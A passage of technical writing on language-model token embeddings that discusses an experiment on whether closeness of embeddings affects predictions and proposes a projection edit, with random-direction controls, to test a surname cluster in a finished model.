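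Most of those neighbours were related words, such as "eight" and "nine" for " seven", so the experiment shows that closeness can matter, but not that spurious closeness does. The effect also appeared during further training and may not occur in a finished model. When Madl used lists of numbers, as in the original work on subliminal learning, the probability reached only 0.017, and Madl does not claim that overlap is the main cause in that case.

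The same kind of edit could test a cluster of surnames in a finished model. Removing the cluster's average direction would also remove much of what makes its members surnames, so it is better to start from the difference between the cluster's average and that of matched control surnames. If $s$ is this difference scaled to length 1 and $c$ is the centroid, the edit for each member is

$$e_i' = e_i - \big((e_i-c)\cdot s\big)\,s$$

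One would then run the model on sentences where one member of the cluster is the correct next token, and compare the probabilities of the other members with those of the control names before and after the edit. As a control for the edit, one would subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction from each row. If the model has tied embeddings, its output needs a separate copy of the matrix, or the edit will also change the names' input embeddings.

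If the other members of the cluster become less likely relative to the control names, and the random edit doesn't have the same effect, their closeness was influencing the model's predictions. If nothing changes, any influence is too small to detect in those sentences. It could still appear in other text, so the test should include both ordinary sentences and the kind of text that seems to have produced the cluster.
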